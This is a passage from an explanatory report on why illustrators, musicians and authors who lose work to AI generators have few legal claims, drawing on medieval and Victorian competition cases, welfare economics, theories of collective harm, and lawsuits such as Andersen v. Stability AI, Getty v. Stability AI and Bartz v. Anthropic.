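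Suppose a record company receives €10 million for its catalogue, passes 25% to its artists and divides that share among them in proportion to their streams. An artist with one in every thousand of the company's streams would receive €2,500, more than the €500 she lost to AI tracks in the royalty pool example. A drummer who played on the same recordings for a flat fee might receive nothing. An unsigned musician would receive nothing from this deal, although AI tracks reduce her streaming income by the same percentage.

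The fee also depends on the music a company already owns, not on the work its musicians later lose. The composer who lost the advert would be paid only if the licence covered some of her older music, and she would receive the same amount if she had kept the commission. A licensed generator could add to her losses by giving cautious advertisers a legally safe way to stop hiring composers.

Collecting societies could pay songwriters more directly, because they divide money among their members by their own rules. French societies are still working out how to do this. The national commission that oversees them recommended in its 2026 report that seven of them, including SACEM, agree on common principles for their first AI licences (Loupia, 2026, *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*). Such a licence would still pay people for songs they had already written. Paying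 musicians for lost work would require a different arrangement, such as the fund that American musicians won after they stopped making records in 1942.

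## Why lost custom is not a legal injury, from the Gloucester schoolmasters of 1410 onward

A business has no legal claim merely because its customers have gone to a competitor. English judges applied this rule in 1410, in a dispute between schoolmasters. It is the main reason illustrators and composers cannot sue when buyers get work from an AI generator instead.

John Hamlyn and Richard Darcy ran the grammar school in Gloucester. They charged 24 or 40 pence a quarter for each child until Thomas More opened another school in the town. After that they could get only 12 pence, a drop of 50% to 70%. When they sued, the judges did not deny the loss, but ruled that the two men had no claim and fined them for bringing one.

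### The mill and the market

Boston University School of Law's *Legal History*, a database of medieval law reports, summarises the arguments. William Skrene, a lawyer for the schoolmasters, compared their school to a market. The owner of an old market could sue someone who damaged it by setting up a new one. But a market owner usually held that right by royal grant, while the schoolmasters had only an appointment from the local prior, who claimed an ancient right to choose them.

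Justice Hankford compared the school to a mill. If my neighbour builds a second mill and takes some of my customers, I lose money but have no claim against him. If he stops the water from reaching my mill, I can sue, because he has interfered with something I have a right to. Hankford called the first kind of loss *damnum absque injuria*, or loss without legal wrong, and lawyers still use the phrase.

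Justice Hill added that the schoolmasters had no property in their posts, and that another qualified teacher was doing something virtuous and charitable that helped the townspeople. Chief Justice Thirning pointed out that a man who hired a tutor to teach his children at home would also cost the town's schoolmaster money. He is probably the closest medieval equivalent to an art editor who makes her own pictures. Thirning also thought that teaching was a spiritual matter, which this court could not try, so the ruling did not depend on competition alone.

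Trade would be very difficult without a rule like this. When a magazine buys 50 pictures a year from a group of ten illustrators, nine of them miss out on each commission. If every such loss gave rise to a claim, the magazine's ordinary business could produce 450 claims a year.

### The tea ships

More was only trying to run a school, but courts later applied the same rule to companies that set out to drive a competitor away. In the 1880s a group of shipowners combined to control the tea trade from certain Chinese ports. They excluded the Mogul Steamship Company, and when it sent ships to collect cargo, they sent more ships and cut their prices until Mogul could not make a profit. They also gave a 5% rebate to customers who used only their ships, and withheld the whole year's rebate from anyone who used another company's.

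Mogul sued for conspiracy and lost in the Court of Appeal in 1889. According to a summary for law students by Casebriefs, a trader can't sue over competition, however "severe and egotistical", unless it involves something like dishonesty, intimidation or molestation. Lord Esher dissented. He thought the group had cut its prices so far below what it needed to stay in business that it was no longer exercising its own freedom to trade, only interfering with Mogul's. Lord Justice Fry, in the majority, thought courts had no power to separate fair competition from unfair.

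In December 1891, the House of Lords agreed with the majority in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*. Most of the judges also thought that the shipowners could not have enforced their agreement against one another. An agreement could therefore be unenforceable without giving those it harmed a right to sue.

The law has changed since then, and a similar cartel would now probably be illegal. Ong (2011), in *Competition Law and the Common Law of Unfair Competition*, identifies two main bodies of law that restrain competition: competition law, and a set of court-made rules called the economic torts. Neither offers much to the ten illustrators if the magazine generates 30 of its 50 pictures. Competition law mainly protects customers from high prices, but the illustrators are complaining that pictures have become cheap.

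The economic torts include persuading a customer to break a contract, but the magazine had not promised the illustrators any future work. A competitor can also be liable for using unlawful means, but Mitchell (2007), in *Economic tort (1)*, expected the House of Lords' ruling in *OBG v Allan* that year to keep such claims narrow. Since then, the unlawful act has generally had to interfere with a customer's freedom to deal with the person who lost the business. Even if a developer copied pictures illegally, it did not interfere with the magazine's freedom to hire the illustrators.

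### A £200 picture for £5

Economists have their own reason for treating lost custom differently from other damage. When soot from a factory ruins a laundry's clean sheets, nobody gains from the damage. A second laundry across the road may cost the first just as much, but customers gain from the lower prices. The second laundry's effect on the first is a pecuniary externality, a loss or gain that reaches other people only through changed prices or demand. In Gloucester, every family that had been paying two shillings saved 12 pence a quarter, exactly what the schoolmasters lost. A family that could afford one shilling but not two could now send a child to school.

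A generator can produce a net gain, as well as move money from one person to another, because it frees illustrators' time. Suppose each of the magazine's 30 generated pictures would have taken an illustrator eight hours and cost £200. The generated version costs £5, including the editor's time, so the magazine gains £195. The illustrator loses £200 but has eight hours free. If she can earn £120 in that time, doing work she likes equally well, she is £80 worse off, and together she and the magazine are £115 better off. For all 30 pictures, the magazine gains £5,850, the illustrators lose £2,400, and the net gain is £3,450.

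If *v* is the value to the illustrator of her freed time, the net gain on each picture is:

(£200 − £5) − (£200 − *v*) = *v* − £5

The original price cancels out, because every pound the magazine no longer pays is a pound the illustrator no longer receives. The result depends on how much her time is worth elsewhere:

| Value of the freed time | Illustrator's loss | Magazine's gain | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
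| £120 | £80 | £195 | £115 |
| £60 | £140 | £195 | £55 |
| £0 | £200 | £195 | −£5 |

The value of her time includes how she feels about the work. If she could earn £120 in a warehouse but would accept £60 less to spend the same hours drawing, then *v* is only £60. The switch wastes £5 per picture if she can find no other work and gets nothing from the spare time, or if she finds other work but dislikes it so much that the pay barely makes up for it.

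The calculation assumes the generated picture is as good as the drawing. If the magazine and its readers would together have paid £30 more for the drawing, the net gain is £30 smaller. But the calculation also leaves out buyers who could never have afforded an illustrator. A village theatre that would pay up to £50 for a poster gains £45 when it gets one for £5. Such gains may be large, since Goldberg estimates that about three quarters of the AI images sold on one stock-image marketplace were additional sales.

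### When the losers stay losers

The magazine could pay the illustrators £2,400 for their loss and still be £3,450 better off. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. But the test does not require anyone to pay, and the magazine has no reason to.

Defenders of the test reply that everybody gains from other people's displacement in the long run. An illustrator buys cheap clothes because machines replaced hand weavers, so she has already benefited from the process that is now taking her work. This argument is fair when the losses are small and fall on different people each time, but less persuasive when one change takes £8,000 a year from someone who earned £20,000. Cheaper illustrations will not make up for that loss, especially since she can already make her own.

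In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that changes in prices can cause real waste when some markets are missing. The standard defence assumes that people can insure themselves against anything that might happen, but no company sells illustrators insurance against image generators. Suppose an illustrator expects to earn £20,000, or £10,000 if a good generator arrives, and each outcome is equally likely. Magazines gain whatever she loses. Before anyone knows the outcome, the magazines could agree to pay her £5,000 if the generator arrives, in return for £5,000 from her if it does not. She would then have £15,000 either way, and the magazines would be no worse off on average. If she were willing to pay them a little extra for the security, both sides would gain from the contract, but they miss out because nobody offers one.

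Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that in economies where some insurance is missing, there are usually taxes and subsidies that would make some people better off and nobody worse off, even if the government cannot create that insurance. Their proof does not identify the right tax for image generators, and a badly chosen one could make matters worse. An illustrator with a guaranteed income would also have less reason to learn another trade.

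The calculation for the 30 pictures also leaves out what illustrators learn by drawing them. If small commissions go mostly to beginners, they pay for the practice that some will need before they can draw covers. An editor who generates a picture of a teapot saves £195 now, but in ten years all editors may have fewer cover artists and have to pay them more. No single editor has much reason to prevent this, because most of the beginners she pays will go on to work for somebody else. A beginner could borrow money and draw for very little until she was good enough to earn more, but few banks would lend against a future career in illustration.

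This argument fails if generators soon draw the covers too, because editors will then need fewer trained artists. Also, no one has shown that generators are reducing the number of beginners, although British advertising agencies now employ fewer young people.

### Setbacks and wrongs

An illustrator can lose a great deal without anyone wronging her. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), a paper on AI and European law, uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm, under which a person is harmed only when somebody wrongfully sets back one of their interests, such as their health, income or career.

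A setback and a wrong can occur separately. An illustrator who loses a commission to a better illustrator suffers a setback, but her rival has not wronged her. Someone who walks through her garden while she is away, without damaging anything, wrongs her but does not set back her interests. A burglar wrongs her and also sets back her interests. This definition of harm requires both, so Hamlyn and Darcy were harmed only if More wronged them by opening his school, and Justice Hill thought More was doing good.

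In everyday speech, people call any serious loss a harm, and a government may reasonably help people who have lost their livelihoods without first finding someone to blame, as it does with unemployment benefits. But artists who say that AI companies have harmed them usually mean that the companies did something wrong.

### Whether developers stole artists' labour

Goetze (2024) argues in *AI Art is Theft* that AI developers stole the labour that went into artists' pictures. This would not be theft in the way that an art heist is, because no artist's pictures have disappeared. Near-copies of training pictures are also too uncommon to be the main complaint.

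The argument comes from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who held that people own themselves, and so own their labour and whatever they make by working on materials they have a right to use. An artist works with ideas, techniques and stories that belong to nobody, so she owns the picture she makes. A developer who trains a model on it without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain. His work on the cake, however hard, does not give him a right to the grain. In Hankford's terms, the developer has diverted the water as well as built a second mill.

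One objection to calling AI training theft is that artists have always learned from other people's pictures without asking, so by that standard nearly all art would be theft. Judge William Alsup reasoned similarly in a 2025 ruling on a text model, comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write. In an essay on the website Red Sails, Clarissou accepts that AI art fits into systems of exploitation, but criticises artists for defending their work as private property.

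Goetze replies that artists who put pictures online expect other artists to learn from them, and generally welcome it. They had no such understanding with companies that collected billions of pictures to build commercial products. Goetze compares them to Facebook users who post personal details so that friends can find them, without agreeing to let advertisers use those details. On this view, any use beyond the shared understanding requires explicit consent.

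This distinction is plausible, at least for pictures that artists posted before they had heard of image generators. But it concerns only the training. The illustrators would lose the commissions even if the developer had bought a licence for every picture.

Another of Goetze's arguments does cover lost work. Locke thought people could take from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture leaves the original where it was, so Goetze applies this condition to opportunities. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only when they benefit the people who are worst off. Generators produce so many pictures so quickly that they crowd out artists who were already poorly paid, while large technology companies profit. Goetze therefore thinks royalties for training would not put things right, because the artists would still have lost their opportunities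 to work.

This argument no longer depends on theft, since it would apply equally to a generator whose developer had paid for everything, and perhaps to the cameras that replaced portrait painters. It is also uncertain who gains most. When the magazine replaces a £200 drawing, it keeps at least £195 and the developer receives at most £5, but the developer could raise its price later if few illustrators were left to compete with it.

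Rawls was also concerned with the worst-off people in society as a whole, and some of those who now get cheap pictures are poorer than the illustrators. But Goetze points out that low-paid workers in East Asia do much of the world's animation and game art, and they have a stronger claim under Rawls's principle than a well-paid illustrator in London.

If the theft argument succeeds, developers wronged the artists whose pictures they copied, even if those artists lost no work. Lost commissions are a harm in Feinberg's sense only if it is unjust for society to leave artists with the losses while others keep the gains. That would be an injustice to artists as a group, and an artist could not prove it by showing what a developer did with her pictures.

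### Many small losses

A collective harm, broadly, is a loss to a group, or to something its members share, that cannot be fully described as violations of individual rights. The term covers at least three situations: many people each losing a little, a fall in a shared pool or wage, and the loss of something that no individual owns. One way to tell them apart is to imagine paying every working artist exactly what they have lost, and then ask what damage remains.

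If the ten illustrators lose £600 each, paying each of them £600 makes up the whole loss. The loss is collective only in that many people suffer it. Smuha uses "collective harm" more narrowly, for the sum of wrongful harms to the members of a group. Her example is the discrimination that people of colour each suffer from a biased facial recognition system.

Smuha also explains why people may not sue even when they have a good case. Often they don't know about the harm or can't prove what caused it, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. The loss may also be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit, which she calls the threshold problem. Both problems apply to the illustrators, because nobody knows who would have drawn the teapot and a lawyer would soon cost more than £600.

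A group lawsuit only combines the claims its members already have, so illustrators who have no individual claim for lost custom cannot gain one by suing together. If each did have a valid claim, they could solve the threshold problem by suing as a group and sharing the cost.

### A lower rate for everyone

Illustrators who keep their commissions still lose money if the usual fee falls, for example from £200 to £150. The Gloucester schoolmasters lost money in this way on every pupil they kept, and musicians suffer a similar loss when AI tracks take a share of a streaming service's royalty pool.

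Each person's share of such a loss is easy to calculate but hard to apportion among its causes. No single generated picture brought the fee down to £150, and the fee would not rise again if one editor stopped using the generator. Smuha describes a similar difficulty with pollution, where each discharge may do little damage but together they cause the harm.

Illustrators also find it difficult to defend the fee individually. Anyone who insists on £200 may lose the job to someone who accepts £150. If they all refused to work for less than £200, the editor might pay it, or she might generate the remaining 20 pictures too. Their bargaining power depends on how much she needs a person to draw those pictures.

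A fund could still restore the illustrators' lost income by paying them £50 for every commissioned picture, but it would have to keep paying for as long as the fee stayed low.

### The way into the profession

Payments to working illustrators would not help a 16-year-old who would have started her career by drawing teapots for magazines. She has not lost any income yet, and she may never learn that the commissions existed. If fewer people can become illustrators, the public may eventually lose something too, including people who have never commissioned a picture.

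This is closest to what Smuha calls societal harm, a wrongful setback to an interest that belongs to society as a whole and is more than the sum of individual interests. One of her examples is the integrity of the courts, which matters even to people who never go to court. Individual lawsuits protect such interests badly, partly because of the knowledge gap and threshold problems.

The public has a less obvious interest in keeping a route into illustration open than in having honest courts. Newspapers once employed many wood engravers, and few people now think society should have kept that trade open after photographs replaced engravings. The case for illustration depends partly on whether people will still want pictures drawn by people, and partly on how valuable it is to make art for a living. Goetze quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who counts art among the activities most closely connected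 with a meaningful life and worries that machines are moving into all of them. People can draw without pay, but few could do it for 40 hours a week.

Smuha suggests that lawmakers learn from European environmental law, which does not rely only on people who can show that pollution has harmed them personally. Developers must assess the effects of certain projects in advance, a public agency collects data, and anyone can ask the authorities for environmental information. A similar agency could ask publishers how many pictures they commission, how many they generate, and how many they buy from beginners. The figures would show whether it was becoming harder for beginners to enter the profession, but somebody would still have to decide whether to help them and who should pay.

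*Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), identifies the same gap in European rules on AI. It finds that the rules apply mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual, and so miss the gradual effects of lawful systems. The analysis is about recommendations and rankings, not creative work, and it calls for better use of existing laws instead of new ones.

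### One artist's consent and another's loss

Individual rights can also fail because one person's decision affects many others. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, illustrates this with two men who have the same tattoo. Adam, a former gang member, posts a photograph of his tattoo on a website for tattoo enthusiasts, hoping it will help identify other members. A company uses the site's pictures to train a system that recognises gang tattoos, and the police then use the system to detain Ben. Because Adam agreed to share his picture and is happy with the result, giving him a stronger right to control his own data would not have helped Ben, who had no say.

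Viljoen calls the connection between Adam and the company a vertical relation, and the connection between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo a horizontal one. Privacy law mostly regulates vertical relations, by asking whether each person agreed to give up their own data. But companies collect much of this data to learn about other people. *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the more familiar example of someone who sends their DNA to a testing company and also reveals information about their relatives, who have not agreed to anything.

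Viljoen is writing about data on people, but something similar can happen with pictures. Suppose a country has 1,000 illustrators, and a developer needs the portfolios of only 100 to build a good generator. It offers £2,000 for each portfolio. Once the generator goes on sale, every illustrator loses £600 a year. In the first year, the 100 who sold are £1,400 better off and the other 900 are £600 worse off. The developer has paid £200,000 in total, with proper consent from everyone whose portfolio it used, and the profession has lost £600,000 in earnings.

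An illustrator who sees this coming still has good reason to sell. If she refuses, the developer will buy someone else's portfolio, and she will lose the £600 anyway. Smuha calls this kind of difficulty the egocentrism problem, because people can give up a protection for their own benefit and leave others exposed. Stronger copyright might raise the price of a portfolio, but it would not give the other 900 illustrators a say in the sale.

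The illustrators' case differs from Ben's because the police detained him, while they lost customers who were free to go elsewhere. Viljoen objects only to uses of data that create or worsen unjust inequality, such as exploitation or domination, not to every use that leaves somebody worse off. The example therefore shows why the sellers' consent cannot settle the matter for everyone else, but it does not show that the others have suffered an injustice.

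Viljoen proposes that the people affected decide together, through democratic institutions, how companies may collect and use data. The 1,000 illustrators, for example, might negotiate as a group over whether the developer could buy any portfolios, and on what terms. They would probably ask for more than £200,000. But if only illustrators had a vote, nobody would represent the village theatre that wanted a £5 poster, or the 16-year-old who had not yet sold a picture.

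## Andersen v. Stability AI and the claims open to a single illustrator

In January 2023, three American artists brought the first copyright class action against companies that make image generators. Sarah Andersen draws the comic *Sarah's Scribbles*, and Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz are also full-time artists. They sued Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion; its competitor Midjourney; and the art site DeviantArt, which had just launched a generator called DreamUp. Nearly four years later, no court has ruled on whether the companies broke the law, but the judge has dismissed the only claim directly about generated pictures crowding out human ones.

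### Five billion pictures

Judge William Orrick set out the artists' allegations in *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). The artists said that Stability had paid an organisation called LAION to collect five billion images from the internet, and had copied them without permission to train Stable Diffusion. They also alleged that the model stored compressed copies of these images, and called it a "complex collage tool" (The Art Newspaper, 2023). Stability denied that the model contained the images. The artists admitted in their complaint that a generated image was unlikely to closely match any particular training image, but argued that every output was derived from copied work.

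Orrick dismissed most of the case in October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures with the U.S. Copyright Office, which American artists must do before they can sue for infringement. Andersen could sue only over the 16 collections she had registered. Her claim that Stability copied those drawings for training survived. She did not list the drawings Stability had used, but Orrick accepted the results of a search for her name on a website that lets artists look through the training data.

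The artists refiled their complaint with seven more plaintiffs, including the fantasy painter Grzegorz Rutkowski, and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Orrick let the copyright claims against all four companies go ahead. He also let five artists sue Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. At this stage he had to assume the artists' factual allegations were true, so he decided only that these claims could succeed if the evidence supported them.

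The copyright and Lanham Act claims are still pending, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the artists may sue on behalf of a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has postponed the hearing twice in 2026, both times because the artists asked for more time, and has not set a trial date.

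The artists proposed six classes, none of which requires members to have lost a commission. Five consist of people who own copyright in pictures that the companies used for training. The sixth consists of artists whose names Midjourney published in a list and users typed into prompts.

### Copying in training

Suppose one of the magazine's ten illustrators used to draw five of its pictures a year and now draws two, because the editor generates the rest. She has lost £600 a year. Suppose also that the generator's developer copied 20 of her drawings in the United States to train its model.

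Her best claim is over those 20 copies. To win, she must show that she owns the copyright in the drawings and that the developer copied them, and the court must reject the developer's fair use defence. American judges are still working out that defence, mostly in cases about books. As a British artist who first published her drawings in Britain, she can sue without registering them.

If she wins, she will probably receive far less than £600. A court might award what the developer would have paid for a licence, which at £2 a drawing comes to £40. She could also ask for the profits the developer made from copying her drawings. But if it made £1 billion and the court divided that equally among five billion pictures, her share would be £4.

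To recover the £600, she would have to show that the magazine stopped commissioning her because the developer copied her drawings. But without those 20 drawings, the developer would still have had nearly 5 billion other pictures, and the editor would have got much the same picture of a teapot.

The illustrator could reply that the developer could not have built the generator without copying artists' pictures. That explains her loss better, but she can sue only over violations of her own rights, and copying other artists' pictures violated theirs.

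The illustrator may not have standing, the right to bring the claim. In Britain, freelancers keep the copyright in their drawings unless they transfer it in writing, but a publisher can make the transfer a condition of the job. In the United States, a signed agreement can make a magazine the legal author of a drawing it commissions. If the illustrator has given up her copyright, the magazine may be able to sue the developer over her drawings while also saving money by using the developer's generator.

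### Infringing output

To sue over the generated teapot itself, the illustrator must identify a drawing of hers that it copies. The two must share a substantial amount of protected expression, not just the subject. The law firm Finnegan notes that Orrick required this similarity when he dismissed the claim over DreamUp's pictures in 2023.

In 2024 Orrick was more receptive to the argument that the model itself contains the artists' work in mathematical form, in which case distributing it might infringe copyright even if most of its output does not. DeviantArt cited a study that tested Stable Diffusion on 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and obtained only 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 images. The artists dispute what the study implies, and Orrick left the question for later. Even if they are right, the magazine's illustrator would still have to connect her drawings in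 the model to her lost commissions.

She would have a much better case if the editor asked for a fox and printed a near-copy of one she had already drawn. She could then claim at least what the magazine would normally pay to reuse the drawing, and might recover much of the fee she lost. But that claim would not cover the other two pictures.

### Style and names

Someone who imitates only the illustrator's style normally does not infringe her copyright. In 1972, a federal court in Illinois gave the example of Picasso, who might own the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women. Other artists could still paint three women in a Cubist style as long as they did not copy his painting.

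AI companies rely on this rule. EVOX Productions has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt, among others, over about 104,000 car photographs. In October 2026 the three companies argued that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

Five of the artists in the Andersen case have tried trademark law instead. They argue that their styles are trade dress, a distinctive appearance that customers associate with one source, like the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle. To win, an artist must identify the elements of her style and show that the public associates the combination with her, that imitations are likely to confuse customers, and that the elements do more than serve a practical function.

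Orrick agreed that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings", and acknowledged that, according to a leading treatise, courts almost always refuse to protect an artist's style as a trademark. He let the claim continue largely because Midjourney had also used the artists' names. A similar claim by the magazine's illustrator would probably fail because few readers know who draws its teapots.

Midjourney's chief executive published a list of more than 4,700 artists to promote the styles its generator could produce. The five artists say this falsely implied that they endorsed the product. Midjourney replied that the model does recognise the names, and that they came from Wikipedia and the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Orrick thought it plausible that customers would be misled and left the question for a later stage. In 2023, Orrick had dismissed the artists' earlier claims under California's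 right of publicity, which restricts the use of a person's name to sell things.

If the editor typed the illustrator's name into a prompt, the result might look more like her work, but readers would not see the prompt and so could not think she had endorsed the picture. She would have a stronger claim if the developer used her name in an advertisement, even if she had lost no work.

### Moral rights

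Moral rights protect an artist's personal connection with her work. They typically let her insist on a credit and object if someone distorts the work. She usually keeps them when she sells the copyright, so they could help an illustrator whose publisher owns her drawings.

But moral rights apply to particular works. The generated teapot is not a distorted version of one of her drawings, and she cannot demand a credit for a picture she did not make. In Britain, neither right covers drawings made for a magazine when the magazine publishes them. The American statute on moral rights covers only originals and signed, numbered editions of up to 200 copies. If the magazine printed the teapot under her name, she could sue in Britain for false attribution, but an editor who generates a picture has little reason to credit her.

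The artists in Andersen also claimed that the companies had removed signatures, captions and other information identifying them. Judge Orrick dismissed this claim permanently because the artists had not alleged that any output was identical to one of their works. He acknowledged that courts disagree about whether the law requires identical copies.

### Unfair competition, unjust enrichment and negligence

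English law has no general rule against unfair competition. The closest claim is passing off, for which the illustrator must show that customers know her work, that someone misled them into thinking they were getting it, and that this damaged her business. She may be able to show that the editor knows her work and that she has lost money, but not that anyone misled the editor, who knows the teapot came from a generator.

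The Andersen artists came closest to suing over displacement when they brought a contract claim against DeviantArt. They said DreamUp's pictures had begun "drowning out the work of human artists" and that the site was competing with its own members. Orrick dismissed the claim because nothing in DeviantArt's terms required it to protect members from competition. The magazine's illustrator has an even weaker claim, since she had no contract for future work.

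The artists also claimed unjust enrichment, asking the companies to hand over what they had gained by using the artists' pictures. Orrick dismissed this claim too, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights. The artists then argued that the companies had really profited from the artists' reputations, but they had not put that argument in their complaint. Orrick let them revise the claim once more, but by autumn 2026 it was no longer part of the case.

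The magazine's illustrator's claim in unjust enrichment fails because English courts generally require the defendant's gain to have come from the claimant. The magazine saves money by generating a picture instead of paying her, but that money was already its own.

A negligence claim fails because the developer had no legal duty to protect her income. Courts rarely impose such a duty when nobody has injured the claimant or damaged her property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin*, an English case from 1972, contractors carelessly cut the power to a steelworks. The owner recovered £768 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 profit on other metal it would have melted if the power had stayed on.

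The illustrator's £600 is like the steelworks' £1,767 because it is lost income that doesn't result from damage to her property. Her case is weaker than the steelworks', because the contractors had been careless. A developer can take great care over its generator, and she can lose more commissions as a result. Courts make an exception when a defendant has accepted responsibility for someone's finances, for example by giving a client professional advice, but the developer has never dealt with her.

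### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers and advertisers, had far more money than any illustrator when it sued Stability AI in London, but it won very little. Under British copyright law, Getty had to show that Stability had copied its photographs in Britain. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that, by the trial, Getty accepted it had no evidence of this. It dropped its claims over training and the generated pictures.

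Getty was left with the argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this because the model's weights did not store the photographs. She did find limited trade mark infringement in some images that earlier versions of the model had generated with Getty's watermarks, according to Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An illustrator without a registered trade mark could not bring the same claim.

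Orrick, applying American law, had accepted a similar argument about the contents of the model only as a claim worth testing, while Smith was ruling after a trial. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty was due to argue its case in the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026). If Getty wins, British artists may find it easier to sue over models trained abroad on their pictures.

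Getty said in a statement published by BusinessCloud that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing just one AI company. It is also suing Stability in California over more than 12 million photographs, and in April 2026 a judge let most of that case go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

Few illustrators could spend even £10,000 on a claim for £600. England has a small claims procedure for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, and the US Copyright Claims Board can award up to $30,000. However, a developer can refuse to take part in the American procedure. An English judge can move a case to a more expensive procedure if it is complicated, as any dispute over how a model stores five billion pictures is likely to be.

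### Losses without claims, and claims without losses

In the United States, artists who registered their pictures before the copying began may have a much stronger claim than those who did not, even if they have lost no work and the others have lost all of theirs. Artists who registered in time can usually choose statutory damages, which do not require them to prove a loss. Courts normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each work.

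The table compares four artists, supposing that an American court has rejected the developer's fair use defence:

| Artist | Income lost to AI each year | Claim over training |
|---|---|---|
| New illustrator whose pictures the developer never copied | £20,000 | None |
| Magazine illustrator with 20 unregistered drawings in the training data | £600 | About £40 in licence fees |
| Magazine illustrator who sold the copyright in her drawings | £600 | None, because the new owner has the claim |
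| Retired cover artist with 40 separately registered paintings in the training data | £0 | At least $30,000 |

The retired artist's heirs could have the same claim, since copyright usually lasts for 70 years after an artist dies. The new illustrator may be competing with a generator trained on those paintings, but she has no right to any money from that claim.

She might still benefit if other artists win. The Andersen plaintiffs are asking for a court order against the companies as well as damages. If a court forced a developer to withdraw its model, some editors might start commissioning again, at least until they found another generator. But this would depend on what other artists owned and whether they chose to settle.

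### Who would own a style

Some artists want lawmakers to protect style, but such a right could also hurt working artists. Suppose all ten of the magazine's illustrators draw funny animals in ink and wash, and the law gives that style to whoever used it first. The illustrator who held that right could stop the editor from generating imitations, but she could also stop the other nine from drawing in the style. If she had learned it from an older illustrator, he might be able to stop her too.

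Musicians already have some reason to worry about copyright extending to style. In 2018, an American appeals court upheld an award of about $5.3 million to Marvin Gaye's family over the song "Blurred Lines", by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams. A dissenting judge warned that the decision had let the family copyright a musical style. The majority denied this, but the case shows how expensive it can be for artists to dispute whether a work was copied or only influenced by another.

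Large companies might also end up owning many of the most valuable styles. Animators and comic artists often work under contracts that give the studio or publisher ownership of what they draw. If owning the drawings meant owning the style, an animator who left a studio after 20 years might have to change how she draws.

A narrower right could apply only to generated pictures, or only when a user types a living artist's name. People could still imitate each other by hand, and well-known artists such as Rutkowski would probably benefit. But many illustrators now use generators, and they could infringe the right by accident if a tool imitated an artist they had never heard of.

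## Authors' lawsuits in the United States and the theory of market dilution

A writer cannot sue an AI company merely for taking her readers, but American authors have got courts to consider that loss by suing over the copying of their books for training. The companies defend the copying as fair use, which depends partly on how it affects the market for the books. Under the theory of market dilution, training harms authors because the model's output takes sales from their books, even if it copies none of them. In June 2025 two federal judges in California disagreed about whether this kind of harm counts against fair use. A judge in New York now has to consider the question in a much larger case.

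### The four factors

Suppose a novelist has published 12 romances, and a developer copies all of them to train a text model. She can sue for copyright infringement, and the developer will probably lose unless it can show that the copying was fair use. The Copyright Act lists four factors for the court to weigh:

- **Purpose and character of the use.** The developer does better if its use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. It does somewhat worse if the use is commercial.
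- **Nature of the copied work.** Novels get more protection than computer code or collections of facts.
- **Amount copied.** The court asks whether the developer took more than its purpose reasonably required.
- **Effect on the market.** The fourth factor asks how the use affects the potential market for the copied work, or its value.

Judges weigh the factors rather than count how many favour each side. In 1985 the Supreme Court called the fourth factor the most important, but a strongly transformative purpose can make it hard for an author to win.

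The fourth factor also covers what would happen if many companies copied in the same way. Removing the novelist's 12 books from a training set of millions might make no noticeable difference to the model. The magazine's illustrator cannot overcome the same problem, but in the novelist's case the court can consider the effect of developers copying everyone's books.

However, dilution is only a reason to reject the developer's defence and does not give her a separate claim for lost sales. If she wins, it is because the developer copied her 12 books. If she also registered them in time, she can collect statutory damages without proving that she lost any sales.

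The Copyright Office supported the theory in its May 2025 report on AI training. It described three ways in which training could damage the market for a work: lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution. The Office pointed out that the Copyright Act refers to any "effect" on the potential market, not only to the effect of infringing copies. It thought the speed and scale of AI generation could dilute royalty pools and the market for works like those in the training data. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory", and courts do not have to follow its view.

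### Schoolchildren and a flood of books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They accepted that Claude had not given its users copies or infringing imitations of their books, but said that training would lead to an explosion of competing works. Judge William Alsup assumed that it would, but ruled that this made no difference. In his *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing works. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original writing, "not to protect authors against competition".

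Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy". Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Facebook's owner over its Llama models. Chhabria reasoned that schoolchildren who learn from books still have to write their own, while one person with a text model can generate countless books with very little time or creativity. He thought that dilution would often be enough for authors to win.

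Even so, both judges ruled that the training in front of them was fair use, and they agreed on the direction of every factor:

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* | *Kadrey v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
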